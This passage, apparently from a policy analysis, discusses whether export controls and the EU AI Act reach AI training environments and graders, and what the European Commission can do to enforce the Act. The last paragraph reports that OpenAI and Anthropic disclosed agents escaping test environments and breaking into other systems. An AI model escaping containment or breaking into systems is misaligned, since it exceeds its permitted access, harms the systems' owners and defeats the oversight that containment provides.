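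Export controls could cover environments, since they apply to software and technical information as well as goods. But American rules have generally exempted software that anyone can download freely. A laboratory might need a licence to sell a private security environment to a foreign company, particularly one on a restricted list. It would probably not need a licence to put the same environment on a public website, even though supporters of restriction worry most about public release.

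The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because it requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on their training methods and on the data they used for training and testing, and to give it to the regulator on request. A regulator could reasonably ask about environments and graders under those headings. The documentation is confidential, so this would help with accountability but give other developers nothing to train on. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

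OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Act does not cover most of what happens in training environments.
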